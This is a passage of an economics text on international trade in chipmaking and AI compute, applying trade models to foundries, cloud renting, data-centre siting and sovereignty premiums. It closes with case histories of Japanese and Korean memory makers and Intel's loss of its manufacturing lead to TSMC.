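The standard model assumes that no firm is big enough to change its own country's costs. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg drop that assumption. In the earlier example, the chip costs $80 in A. If B's cost falls steadily from $100 when B has none of the market to $70 when it has all of it, a firm in B can offer the chip for $79. Every buyer accepts, so the firm supplies the whole world, its cost drops to $70, and it makes $9 a chip. A can therefore no longer keep the industry at a cost of $80, and there are no longer multiple equilibria.

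Other firms in B can make the same offer, so competition pushes the price down to $70, and many small firms may end up sharing the orders. The possibility of a large price cut is enough to bring the industry to the country that is cheaper at equal scale. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg also assume that each industry is small compared with the economies of both countries, so either has enough workers to host it. Under a commonly used description of consumer tastes, both countries then gain from trade, which also removes Graham's worry.

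The result depends on firms being able to grow without limit. If the firm in B could supply only half of the market, its cost would be $85 and it would lose money on its offer of $79. Its cost falls below $80 only when it supplies more than two thirds of the market. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg accept that binding limits on a firm's growth would bring back the multiple equilibria, including some in which the wrong country has the industry.

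Growing slowly is possible but raises another problem. Suppose the world buys 100 million chips a year and the firm in B adds a fifth of the market each year. At a price of $80, it loses $280 million in the first year, $320 million in the second and $120 million in the third, then earns $320 million in the fourth and $1 billion in the fifth. It comes out well ahead only if the price stays at $80. But the low cost comes from external economies, so by the fifth year any other firm in B can also make the chip for $70. Their competition brings the price down to $70, and the pioneer never recovers the $720 million it lost. This problem does not arise in the original argument, because the firm reaches full scale at once and never sells at a loss.

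This objection therefore applies poorly to leading-edge foundries, because no entrant could build the capacity to make two thirds of the world's advanced wafers before selling its first wafer. It applies much better to chip designers, which can place larger orders with an existing foundry, at least when the foundry has spare capacity.

TSMC complicates matters because it already provides much of what Taiwan's plants would otherwise get from other firms. It trains many of the engineers and gives the suppliers much of their work. If another country became clearly better, TSMC could in principle build there on a large scale, bring suppliers with it and keep the savings. Small firms could not coordinate such a move. TSMC starts each new process near its research centre in Taiwan, which suggests that its knowledge is hard to move, even for the firm that owns it. But one company still decides where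 to build, so a government that wants the plants can negotiate with it directly.

Even where Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg are right that luck does not choose between equilibria, history still matters because an early lead can persist. They note that if productivity also depends on past output, the country with the initial advantage wins the first period, learns from it and keeps the industry from then on. This is the only possible outcome, and it is predictable from the starting costs. Suppose country A starts with costs 1 percent lower than country B's, takes the whole industry and builds up a lead of 30 percent. If B's wages later fell by 10 percent, B would be the better place to start the industry afresh but would still not get it.

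### How a leader falls behind when technology changes

National leads do end, and the leader's own success can be the reason. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) describe two countries with equal workforces that make food and manufactured goods. Food production never improves, while manufacturing improves with experience, which firms in the same country share. If 60 percent of the world's spending goes on manufactures and the leader makes all of them, its workers earn 60 percent of world income and the follower's workers earn 40 percent. The leader's wage is therefore 1.5 times the follower's.

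Suppose wages are $150 a day in the leading country and $100 in the follower. With the old technology, an experienced worker in the leading country makes 100 units a day, so each unit costs $1.50. A new technology then arrives that lets an inexperienced worker make 80 units a day, rising to 200 with practice. In the leading country, the new method would cost $1.88 a unit at first, so firms there keep the old one. In the follower, it costs $1.25, so firms there adopt it and begin to win customers from the leader. As they gain experience, their output per worker passes 100 units a day, and eventually their country takes the lead.

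Adoption depends heavily on how productive the new technology is at first. If an inexperienced worker made only 60 units a day, each unit would cost $1.67 even at the follower's wages, and neither country would adopt the new method, although it would eventually double output per worker.

Firms in the leading country have good reason to delay switching to the new technology. Because they share what they learn, a firm that switched early would bear the high initial costs while its competitors got the benefit. Even a firm that expected all the others to switch would do better to wait and copy them later. Brezis and colleagues suggest that a well-informed government could help by paying firms to adopt the new technology before it was profitable. The government would need to know in advance whether a technology will reach 200 units or stop at 90.

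They list four conditions for leapfrogging: the wage difference must be large, the new technology must look worse than the old to experienced producers, experience with the old must be of little use with the new, and the new must have much more potential. Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. Dutch income per head was about 50 percent above Britain's in 1700 and about 12 percent below it by 1820, but these figures cannot show that Dutch firms turned down new machinery because Dutch wages were high. They also thought Japan might be overtaking the United States, which did not happen.

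The conditions hold only partly in chip manufacture. Machines make up much of the cost of a leading-edge plant, so low wages help a follower less than they did in cotton spinning. New processes begin with low yields, but TSMC keeps most of what it learns, so it has good reason to adopt them anyway. Studies disagree about how much experience with older processes helps with a new one.

A follower is more likely to get a chance to lead from a new technology than from the next improvement to the existing one. The new technology might be a way of making chips for which TSMC's experience is of no use. A country may try such a method early because its wages are low, or because it cannot buy the best existing machines. In the second case, it compares the unproven method with older equipment and may accept yields that TSMC would reject. Export controls have put China in roughly that position.

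### Which model fits which layer

No single model covers the whole supply chain, because the layers differ in where knowledge stays and how fast a newcomer can grow. The matches between models and layers below are judgements, and the one for leading-edge fabrication has the most evidence.

| Layer | Model that fits best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabrication | Learning that widens a national lead | Costs fall with experience, only part of it reaches foreign plants, and no entrant can quickly supply most of the market. TSMC could still take some of Taiwan's lead elsewhere. |
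| Memory chips | Leapfrogging between generations | Experience with one generation often did little for the next, and knowledge crossed borders about as easily as it passed between domestic rivals. |
| Advanced packaging | A cluster of related industries | The work follows directly from fabrication, and TSMC leads in both. |
| Lithography machines | Economies of scale inside one firm | The Dutch lead is really the lead of one company, ASML. |
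| Chip design | The large price-cutting firm | A designer can grow by ordering more from a shared foundry and keeps much of the saving. Software and reserved supplies slow it down. |
| Training clusters | None of the national models fits well | Owners gain little from neighbouring clusters and replace their chips every few years, so today's power supply and building times matter more than past output. |

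## How compute differs from manufactured goods in trade

Economists built their standard models of trade for goods such as cars and cloth. A factory makes the product near its engineers and suppliers, a ship carries it abroad at some cost, and the buyer then owns it. Accelerators fit that description fairly well, but compute fits it badly because a customer can use a cluster in another country with only data crossing the border.

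Each of these assumptions affects the results. Shipping costs give a factory a reason to be near its customers. Local know-how makes early production self-reinforcing, as in Krugman's learning model. A buyer who owns a product outright can keep using it even after a dispute with the seller. All three assumptions hold less well when a country sells access to a cluster.

### Selling chips and selling access

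A country can import accelerators and run them at home, or its companies can rent clusters abroad. The World Bank's *Compute* compares buying and renting for a single user. Buying gives exclusive use of the newest hardware but requires a lot of money upfront. Renting lets a customer add capacity at short notice but gets expensive for heavy, steady work.

Renting compute for several years can cost much more than owning the hardware. Carpinelli and colleagues' rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs cost $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run. At the lowest listed rent of $6.6 million a year, a user who needed the rack for three months would pay $1.65 million. Over four years, owning it would cost $5.3 million, while renting it would cost about $17 million even if rents fell by 29 percent a year. Large customers negotiate lower rents, but a heavy user with a site and a power connection still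 has good reason to import chips if the exporting country allows the sale.

Customs officers can count imported chips, but official statistics capture very little of the trade in access to them. The World Bank puts American exports of cloud computing and data storage at $8.3 billion in 2023, or 4 percent of the three largest cloud companies' revenue. That implies revenue of about $208 billion. Most of it may have come from American customers, but if a quarter came from abroad, foreign sales were about $52 billion, more than six times the recorded exports.

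One likely reason for the gap is that cloud companies often serve foreign customers through local subsidiaries. If a German company rents servers in Frankfurt from Amazon's European subsidiary, statisticians normally record a sale within Europe, although an American firm owns the servers. A company that uses its own foreign cluster may record no sale to a customer.

World Bank estimates based on company reports put the American share of world cloud exports at 87 percent in every year from 2016 to 2021. China's share rose from 1 to 6 percent, and Germany's fell from 10 to 6 percent. These shares probably reflect the nationality of the cloud companies better than the location of their servers. They also cover every kind of cloud service, so they are a poor guide to trade in training compute.

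### Hardware at a world price

In a Ricardian model, countries differ in how productively they make things, and each exports what it makes relatively cheaply. The cost of making goods such as clothing can differ greatly between countries, because wages make up much of it and vary widely. The cost of AI clusters differs much less because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, computing equipment accounts for most of the investment in an AI data centre and costs about the same everywhere.

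Over four years the rack costs $5.3 million, of which $0.8 million is running costs. A country that halved those running costs would save $0.4 million, or less than 8 percent of the total. Even free electricity, staff and maintenance would save only 15 percent.

A country with ordinary electricity prices can therefore host clusters at nearly the lowest cost in the world. Very cheap electricity gives a country only a small advantage, which a tariff on servers, a higher interest rate or customers' worries can easily cancel.

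### Training travels better than inference

Trade economists often model the cost of shipping as an iceberg cost, as if part of the cargo melted on the way. If a seller must ship 1.1 units for one to arrive, the cost factor τ is 1.1. For training compute, τ is extremely close to 1.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a study of possible data-centre sites in 149 countries, estimates that sending a gigabyte of data uses about 0.06 kilowatt-hours. A 100-megawatt cluster that trains a model for 90 days uses 216 million kilowatt-hours. Sending it 10 petabytes of training data would use 600,000 kilowatt-hours, 0.3 percent of that amount, and sending back a finished model of 2 terabytes would use 120 kilowatt-hours. If the developer instead built the cluster at home and imported the same electricity over long power lines, a 5 percent transmission loss would waste 10.8 million kilowatt-hours.

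A developer can train a model wherever it can get enough power, as long as the chips are close to one another. GZERO Media (2026) cites this as part of the reason companies are interested in Trinidad and Tobago, which is far from the main centres of AI research.

Inference is harder to move because a user is often waiting. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, break the wait into four parts:

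total delay = user to nearby server + m × (nearby server to cluster and back) + queue + computing time

Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a cluster 10,000 kilometres away takes at least 0.1 seconds. If a task requires a nearby server and the distant cluster to exchange messages m times, the distance adds at least 0.1m seconds, which is 0.1 seconds for one exchange and 2 seconds for 20.

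How close an inference site needs to be to its users depends on the task. Small delays matter for live speech and robot control, but someone who waits ten seconds for a chatbot's answer will hardly notice another tenth of a second, and a company that processes documents overnight can use a cluster on another continent. GZERO Media's report that inference sites need to be much closer to users because even small delays matter is therefore too broad.

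Moving work between clusters has other costs. A chatbot's cluster stores intermediate results from earlier in the conversation, and a new cluster may have to compute them again. Suppose a request costs 10 cents to process, including 1 cent for electricity. A site with half-price power saves half a cent. If the new cluster has to repeat a tenth of the computing, that costs about 1 cent, so the request should stay where it is. In Luo and Yang's simulation, such costs sharply reduce the gains from moving, though they designed it to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit it to a real company's traffic.

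### Why a large home market matters less

Krugman showed in 1980 that a country with unusually large demand for a product may end up exporting it. Economists call this the home-market effect. It requires both economies of scale and delivery costs.

Suppose a firm has 70 buyers in a large country and 30 in a small one, and shipping to a buyer abroad costs $10. Shipping costs $300 in total if its factory is in the large country and $700 if it is in the small one. If a second factory would cost more than $300, the firm builds only one, puts it in the large country and exports to the small one. Without economies of scale, it would build one in each country and export nothing.

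Now suppose shipping costs 10 cents per unit. The large country's advantage falls from $400 to $4. If the small country can make each unit 5 cents more cheaply, it saves $5 on the 100 units and gets the factory.

In a model with many firms, cheap delivery has a more surprising effect. Elhanan Helpman and Krugman published a version in 1985 in which wages are equal in both countries. If the large country has a share s of world demand, its share of firms is:

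1/2 + (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) × (s − 1/2)

The formula applies until the share reaches 100 percent. The term φ = τ^(1 − σ) measures how easily goods cross the border, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. The table assumes the large country has 70 percent of demand and σ is 5. The last column gives the saving in unit cost a firm would need before it left the large country when all other firms are there.

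| Delivery cost | Large country's share of firms | Saving needed to attract a firm to the small country |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | Some firms are already there |
| 10% | 100% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.4% |
| None | Demand does not decide it | Any saving at all |

When production costs are equal, cheaper delivery lets the large market attract every firm, because firms there can serve other markets cheaply. But it also means that a smaller cost advantage elsewhere can draw those firms away. At a delivery cost of 1 percent, a difference in electricity prices could be enough to move the industry.

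Training has very low delivery costs, and its average cost probably changes little with size among large clusters, so both conditions for the home-market effect are only weakly met. American demand alone would not keep training sites in the United States. The speed of construction there better explains why the sites are in the country.

Local demand matters more for inference that needs a fast response and for data that cannot legally leave a country. If a law requires hospitals to process patients' records domestically, data centres abroad cannot serve them. The country then needs its own data centres, but these serve only local customers. The home-market effect appears if local demand pays for a large, efficient site that can also serve neighbouring countries.

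There is some evidence that large markets attract data centres. The World Bank notes that many of the middle-income countries with a fair number of data centres, including Brazil, India and Malaysia, have large markets and serve as regional hubs. But *Data center and AI investment in emerging markets* (2026), from the IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, also lists reliable power, fibre links, land, finance and predictable rules as factors that attract them. A country with a large digital economy often has several of these, so the effect of demand alone is hard to measure.

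### Who owns the cluster and who can switch it off

A country that hosts a cluster often receives little of the cluster's income. If a foreign company owns the rack described earlier and rents it out for $6.6 million a year, the $0.2 million of running costs is 3 percent of the rent. The host country also earns something from construction and taxes, but most of the rent pays for imported chips or goes to the foreign owner as profit. The country's gross exports of computing services could therefore be large while its people earn little from them.

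It is also hard to tell who controls compute from where it is located. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of public cloud GPUs that divides countries into three groups. Those in the "Compute North" have enough hardware to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" can mainly run finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have almost nothing. A European country could be in the North because of accelerators owned by Amazon or Microsoft, which must also obey American law.

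A country can also keep legal control of data that it stores abroad. Estonia does this through what it calls a data embassy, which it set up in Luxembourg in 2017, according to the World Bank. Estonia owns the hardware, and Luxembourg gives the site the same rights as an ordinary embassy.

The difference between buying chips and renting compute abroad matters most in a dispute. *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that since 2018 the United States has required approval for exports of advanced chips to restricted buyers. Such a rule stops future deliveries, but chips that have already arrived usually keep working. If a country owns 100,000 accelerators and retires 30 percent of them annually, it still has 70,000 one year after a ban. A country that rents 100,000 accelerators abroad could lose access to all of them in a day. Governments can also restrict rentals, as the United States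 has begun to do for Chinese companies.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) cites export controls and sanctions as reasons many regions want more computing power of their own. How much they should pay for it depends on what they would lose if foreign supply were cut off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be copied for less than $10 million in 2026, so a determined government can build an older model. Keeping up with the frontier would be much harder, because the cost of the final training run there has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A country that mainly wants to translate documents therefore has less to lose from a cut-off than one that wants the best available model for its armed forces.

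The cluster's owner also takes a risk, because once it has installed its racks, the host government could raise taxes, cut the power or seize the equipment. The owner and its customers will want better terms in return, so the risk works like a trade cost that depends on politics instead of distance.

### When the cheapest host is full

In the simplest Ricardian model, the cheapest country supplies every customer. With compute, a country that can host clusters cheaply soon runs out of power connections or chips, so customers have to turn to more expensive countries.

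Suppose country A can supply 40 units of computing at a cost of $100 each, B can supply 30 at $105, and C can supply 100 at $112. If customers want 60 units, A sells all it has and B sells 20. The price is $105, so A earns $5 a unit above its cost. If customers want 100 units, C supplies the remaining 30 and the price rises to $112, so A earns $12 a unit above its cost and B earns $7. B and C export even though neither is the cheapest producer.

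Starting early also gives a country some advantage, but only while accelerators are scarce. A country with cheap electricity cannot export computing if other buyers have already reserved the accelerators, so who exports depends partly on which buyers signed contracts first.

### Cheap power and distrust in Lokshin's model

Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, combined most of these features in a World Bank model to examine whether developing countries with cheap energy could become exporters of AI computing. The model is Ricardian, limits each country's capacity, and is fitted to data from 85 countries. In it, customers can buy training from anywhere, but inference carries a cost for delay. Each pair of countries also has a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost that reflects how much the buyer distrusts the host.

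In simplified form, a customer compares the cost of computing at home with:

price from abroad = production cost × (1 + delay cost) × (1 + sovereignty premium)

The table uses invented figures. A unit of computing costs $100 to produce in the foreign host and $110 in the customer's own country. Delay adds 5 percent to the cost of inference and nothing to the cost of training.

| Sovereignty premium | Training from abroad | Inference from abroad | What the customer imports |
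|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $105 | Both |
| 8% | $108 | $113 | Training only |
| 15% | $115 | $121 | Neither |

Lokshin found that several developing countries are among the cheapest producers of compute, even without subsidies. But production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent across countries, because most of the cost is hardware, which has a world price. Distrust between developing-country hosts and buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was enough to eliminate nearly all of the exports.

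The same distrust would do much less harm to trade in a product with larger cost differences between countries. If a shirt cost $6 to make in a developing country and $11 in the buyer's country, a 15 percent premium would raise the import price to $6.90, and the trade would continue. Lokshin therefore describes computing as the easiest traded sector to enter on cost and the most sensitive to small policy obstacles.

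According to Lokshin, a would-be exporter of compute should worry less about the price of electricity than about whether customers trust that courts will enforce data-protection rules, regulation will be stable and the power company will honour its contract. Access to finance and good political relations with the buyer also matter. Subsidising electricity may therefore be a poor use of a government's money.

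The finding about costs is stronger than the finding about trust, because hardware prices are much easier to observe than distrust. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) lists the model's data, including electricity prices, temperatures, construction costs, earthquake risk and measured internet delays between countries. The grid reliability index is less objective. It combines a World Bank governance ranking with a grid quality score that Lokshin assigned, and adjusts for sanctions. If the model exaggerates how unreliable poorer countries seem to customers, it will underestimate their exports. Actual contracts would be a better test, since they could show how large a discount customers demand for using a less trusted host.

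Because the premium differs for each pair of countries, a host that one buyer avoids may suit another. bne IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* describes China as the biggest customer for Siberian data centres, while Russia has been cut off from Western technology and markets since 2022. That fits Lokshin's account, but Siberia is also close to northern China, so a shorter delay may explain some of its appeal.

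Foreign ownership could also reduce the premium. A German customer that hesitates to rent from a Kenyan company might accept a site in Kenya that Microsoft owns and runs. The customer would still have to trust Kenya's government and power grid, but it could hold Microsoft responsible for its data. However, most of the rent would then go to Microsoft rather than a Kenyan firm.

### Cloud computing as a commodity

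*The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Lokshin in treating cloud services like an ordinary commodity. It defines a standard unit of data processing, which every country produces with the same technology and under constant returns to scale. Doubling all the inputs therefore doubles the output, so average cost is the same for small and large producers.

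Their model follows the Heckscher-Ohlin theory of trade, named after two Swedish economists. In that theory, countries have the same technology but different resources, and each exports goods that make heavy use of what it has in abundance. A country with plenty of cheap energy should export products that need a lot of it. De Freitas and colleagues add two costs that the original theory leaves out:

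unit cost = energy + capital and digital infrastructure + skilled labour + regulatory compliance + risk

Under these assumptions, history has no lasting effect on who leads. If country A can process a unit for $100 and country B for $98, B wins the next customer even if A has a thousand data centres and B has none. A country can lose its lead as soon as its electricity gets more expensive or its rules become less predictable.

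The World Bank's *Data as a Commodity*, which four of the same economists wrote, says a country has a "latent" advantage if it has low-cost energy or growing demand but has not yet attracted investment. It names Brazil and Kenya among the countries that are using their resources to compete. But it warns that the cloud market tends to concentrate in a few hubs with "winner-takes-all" dynamics. Constant returns alone cannot explain this concentration, so something else must favour established hubs, such as scarce grid connections, shared fibre networks or the reputation of the companies already there.

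Resource-based theory also works less well when resources can move. Heckscher and Ohlin's theory usually assumes that capital stays in its own country, but Amazon can raise money in New York, buy chips made in Taiwan and install them in Brazil. Brazil then needs to supply only what Amazon cannot bring, mainly electricity, land, a grid connection and dependable rules. A country can therefore host a lot of compute with little capital or technology of its own.

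### Speed in Carnegie's ten-country model

In their model for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and colleagues also give electricity prices a minor role, but they treat speed as the most important factor, whereas Lokshin emphasises trust most. The table shows how changes would affect a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime.

| Change | Loss of lifetime value |
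|---|---|
| It opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| It loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity costs 50% more | $221 million |
| It opens three months late | $178 million |
| The government puts moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| A hotter climate makes cooling less efficient | $60 million |

A three-month delay costs almost as much as a 50 percent rise in electricity prices, so rankings can change quickly. Germany comes last of the ten countries because it has the longest building times. India would rise from fifth to second if its developers finished a year sooner, while an 18-month delay would drop the United Arab Emirates to fourth.

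Europe's recent record fits this result. In June 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building large AI sites. By December, the Texas site was running an estimated 100,000 chips. By June 2026, nobody had begun construction under the European programme.

Carnegie's and Lokshin's results differ partly because their models cover different factors. The Carnegie model, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, includes construction, equipment, operating costs, taxes, building times and revenue, but not customers' distrust of the host country. It also assumes that a hyperscaler pays for the site with its own cash, so high borrowing costs in a country don't count against it. Those assumptions suit an American company looking for a site for its own AI models. Lokshin's model is more useful for a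 developing country seeking foreign customers.

Speed and trust may also be connected. A developer that doubts whether a permit will hold up in court will wait for more assurances before it orders the chips. But a government could shorten a queue for grid connections within a year or two, whereas it may need decades to earn a reputation for honouring contracts.

### Where scale still matters

Hosting large training clusters has roughly constant returns to scale. A second cluster costs about as much as the first, data is cheap to move, and the hardware sells at a world price. The locations of recent record-size clusters are consistent with this. Northern Virginia has about 13 percent of the world's operating data-centre capacity, according to *Moving bits instead of watts*, but companies have built some of the largest AI clusters in Texas, Indiana and Tennessee, where they could get power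 quickly.

Hosting might still have one self-reinforcing advantage. If a country's first foreign customers have a good experience, later ones may demand a smaller sovereignty premium. In the example above, a host whose premium fell from 15 to 8 percent would start to win training orders, which would add to its track record. Nobody appears to have measured how fast trust grows, and one seizure or long blackout could destroy that trust.

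Chip designers and manufacturers still benefit from scale and experience, and a country cannot gain either by providing land and power for data centres. Local engineers who run a cluster of 100,000 accelerators learn how to operate it, but very little about how to make the chips inside. Subsidising data centres is therefore unlikely to start a chip industry.

Control of supply also has something like increasing returns. If one country's companies provide 20 percent of the world's computing power and withdraw it, the remaining suppliers would have to expand by 25 percent to replace it. If they provide 70 percent, the others would have to expand by 233 percent. Making the share three and a half times as large therefore makes the required expansion more than nine times as large. As long as its companies obey its government, a dominant country can make more credible threats than its market share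 suggests.

Threats to cut off access to compute also give customers a reason to leave. Each time a country cuts off a customer, other buyers may slightly raise their sovereignty premium, the extra amount they would pay to avoid depending on that country, and some will pay more for a domestic supplier. A rival that customers trust more could take business from American cloud companies even at a higher price, whereas those companies have little to fear from a rival whose only advantage is electricity that costs a few cents less.

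## Memory chips, Intel and China as test cases

A firm or country whose lead is locked in should keep it through ordinary setbacks, even if a rival could do the work just as cheaply at the same scale. If a temporary policy shifts the lead, the shift should outlast the policy. The lead in chipmaking has changed hands several times since the 1970s, so the industry's history is a partial test of both predictions. The table shows how many of the ten largest chip companies by revenue came from each country, using a list that Bown and Wang compiled.

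| Year | United States | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1990 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2000 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2010 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Japan went from three firms to five and then to none in forty years. The American recovery after 2010 came from companies that design chips but own no factories. The US share of world chipmaking capacity fell throughout, from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020.

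### Japan's rise in memory chips

American companies that made memory chips for sale held the whole American DRAM market in 1975, according to the Cato Institute. Japanese firms became large exporters with the 16-kilobit generation around 1980 and dominated the 64-kilobit generation that followed, even though the American companies' experience should have protected them.

Bown and Wang describe several Japanese advantages that had little to do with past output. The government gave chipmakers tax breaks and, from 1976 to 1979, helped them pool their research so they would not all pay for the same work. Banks affiliated with the chipmakers lent them money to build plants even in downturns, which American firms could not match. High American interest rates and a strong dollar also made Japanese goods cheap abroad.

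American firms complained most about the Japanese market. Japan's biggest chip buyers were also its biggest chipmakers, and the American firms accused them of buying from one another and shutting out foreign suppliers, with the Japanese government's tacit approval.

### Whether Japan needed a protected home market

In *Market Access and International Competition* (1986; final version 1988), Baldwin and Krugman tried to measure how much that closed market mattered. They built a model of competition in 16-kilobit chips from 1978 to 1983 and set its parameters to reproduce the actual prices and market shares. Then they ran it again with the Japanese market open.

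In the model, each firm chooses its capacity when the generation begins and keeps it running to the end. Yield improves with every batch, so output at time t is:

output = K^(1 + θ) × t^θ

Baldwin and Krugman set θ, which determines how fast yield rises, at 0.39. At that value, unit cost falls by about 18 percent each time cumulative output doubles. A firm with twice the capacity makes 2.6 times as many working chips, because it also learns faster. A firm that loses customers in one market therefore becomes less competitive in every market.

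Baldwin and Krugman simplified the industry to six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. American firms had about 84 percent of sales outside Japan but only 13 percent in Japan, although chips cost little to ship. In the model, a hidden tariff of 26 percent would explain the difference. Baldwin and Krugman had no direct data on costs, so they assumed that every firm just broke even and inferred costs from prices. At equal output, American costs would have been about 6 percent lower than Japanese costs. But each Japanese firm sold more chips than each American one, about 70 percent of them at home, and had a slightly lower marginal cost.

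| | Japan closed, as in the actual market | Both markets open | Both markets closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Price in the United States | $1.47 | $1.30 | $1.49 |
| Price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 | Above $2 |
| Change in American welfare | | +11% | −1% |
| Change in Japanese welfare | | +6% | Lower |

In the model, Japan's exports depended on a protected home market. With both markets open, no Japanese firm would find it worthwhile to enter, because lower home sales would raise its costs and higher costs would reduce its sales further. On the model's learning curve, a Japanese firm left with only its exports would have had average costs almost 40 percent higher.

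Protection still reduced Japan's welfare, measured as the gains of chip buyers plus the profits of chipmakers. Japanese buyers paid about 7 percent more than they would have with open markets, and competition among the chipmakers left no extra profit to offset this.

In Baldwin and Krugman's model, only two firms could have broken even if each had expected its rivals to keep their output fixed, which is the usual assumption. For nine firms to break even, they had to assume that firms competed much less aggressively. They thought the model might exaggerate the benefits of scale, perhaps because yields improve partly with time and not only with output. The hidden tariff is also a residual, so it includes anything else that kept American firms out of Japan. Finally, they assumed that firms learn nothing from their rivals, but Irwin and Klenow later found substantial spillovers between memory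 makers, which would have made a Japanese firm less dependent on its home sales.

The welfare result covers a single generation of chips. It leaves out any advantage that Japanese firms carried into the next generation, which they dominated, and any benefit to other Japanese industries. The simulation is good evidence that protection can create an exporter when learning is steep, but weaker evidence that Japan lost overall.

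### Korea's turn

Japan's experience in making memory chips was not enough to protect its lead. Samsung and Hyundai had joined the ten largest chip companies by 2000, and Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999.

American trade policy unintentionally helped new chipmakers outside Japan and the United States. Under threat of tariffs, Japan agreed in 1986 to limit its chip exports and to let American firms supply 20 percent of its market by 1992. Bown and Wang note that the agreement steadied chip prices, which made it profitable for companies elsewhere to enter. For example, a newcomer that spends $3 to make a chip could not survive at a price of $2.50, but at $3.20 it would stay in business while its costs fell.

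Flamm (1993) describes how the Japanese government responded to American complaints in the early 1980s by pressing its chipmakers to cut exports. American firms took the cuts as proof that Japan had planned all along to drive out its competitors and then raise prices.

According to Goldberg and colleagues, the Korean government named chips a strategic product in its plan for 1977 to 1981, when income per head was only $459. It protected the home market, built an industrial estate and paid for most chip research through the 1980s. The Korean firms Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai also got technology from abroad through 22 agreements with foreign companies, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985, and each bought a company in the United States. Japanese firms shared much less technology because they saw the Koreans as future competitors.

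Several causes coincided, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. At the least, a lead in memory chips did not last when a well-financed follower could obtain the technology and a new generation of chips arrived every few years.

Korea has kept its lead for longer. Samsung was the world's second-largest chip company in 2000, 2010 and 2020, and by 2024 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made nearly all the world's DRAM. This fits the rising cost of memory plants, which left fewer firms able to afford each new generation.

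CXMT, a Chinese company backed by the city of Hefei, has since entered even this market. It had 9.5 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). It earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of the year, after losing $785 million in the same period of 2025. A severe memory shortage explains much of that profit, so CXMT will face a harder test when prices fall.

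### How Intel lost the manufacturing lead to TSMC

Intel had nearly every advantage that should protect a leader. It was the world's largest chip company by revenue in 2000, 2010 and 2020. In 2018 its revenue was about $71 billion, twice TSMC's. It had made more advanced processors than anyone else. In 2011 it began producing three-dimensional transistors, which leak less current, more than three years before TSMC produced them in volume.

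| Year | Intel | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Starts its 22-nanometre process, the first with three-dimensional transistors | Starts its 28-nanometre process |
| 2014 | Starts its 14-nanometre process, later than planned | Begins making processors for Apple's phones |
| 2018 | Ships very few 10-nanometre chips | Makes comparable 7-nanometre chips in volume |
| 2019 | Makes 10-nanometre chips in volume, about three years late | Begins using extreme ultraviolet light |
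| 2020 | Says its next process is a year behind target | Makes 5-nanometre chips in volume |

Labels such as "10 nanometres" can exaggerate how far Intel fell, because Intel's 10-nanometre process packed transistors about as tightly as TSMC's 7-nanometre one. Bown and Wang cite an estimate that TSMC had 92 percent of production below 10 nanometres and Samsung had the other 8 percent, but that cut-off excludes Intel's comparable chips. Even so, Intel had gone from a clear lead to a clear lag in less than ten years.

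One reason is that foundries made most phone processors, while Intel's processors went mainly into personal computers and servers. By 2014 people were buying well over a billion smartphones a year, about four times the number of personal computers. Intel had turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone. Paul Otellini, its chief executive at the time, said in 2013 that sales were a hundred times what anyone had expected.

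Phone orders filled TSMC's plants and helped pay for new processes, because Apple wanted a better processor every year. Phone processors are also small, so each one is less likely to contain a defect when a process is new. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 61 percent of 1-square-centimetre chips work, compared with about 5 percent of 6-square-centimetre server chips. TSMC could therefore sell phone chips while it was still removing the defects that would have ruined larger ones.

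Volume does not fully explain why Intel fell behind TSMC. Samsung also made phone processors, including Apple's before 2014, and it fell behind too. Intel's own technical choices probably account for much of the timing. It tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single step, and for years it could not get a good yield. Intel did this without extreme ultraviolet light, but TSMC didn't use it for its first 7-nanometre process either, and that process was a smaller step from the one before.

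Scale, cash and experience were therefore not enough to protect Intel from the effects of making a bad decision and missing a large new market. Its experience came from making computer processors, and TSMC soon had more orders for its newest process from other kinds of customer.

Intel's sales held up much better than its manufacturing. It was still the largest chip company by sales in 2020, two years after TSMC overtook it in manufacturing, largely because so much computer software ran only on Intel-type processors. Apple began replacing Intel's processors in its computers that year, after adapting its own software. The need to adapt software slowed customers from leaving Intel, but a customer that controlled its own software could still leave. The largest buyers of Nvidia's chips are in a similar position to Apple's.

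### What subsidies have achieved

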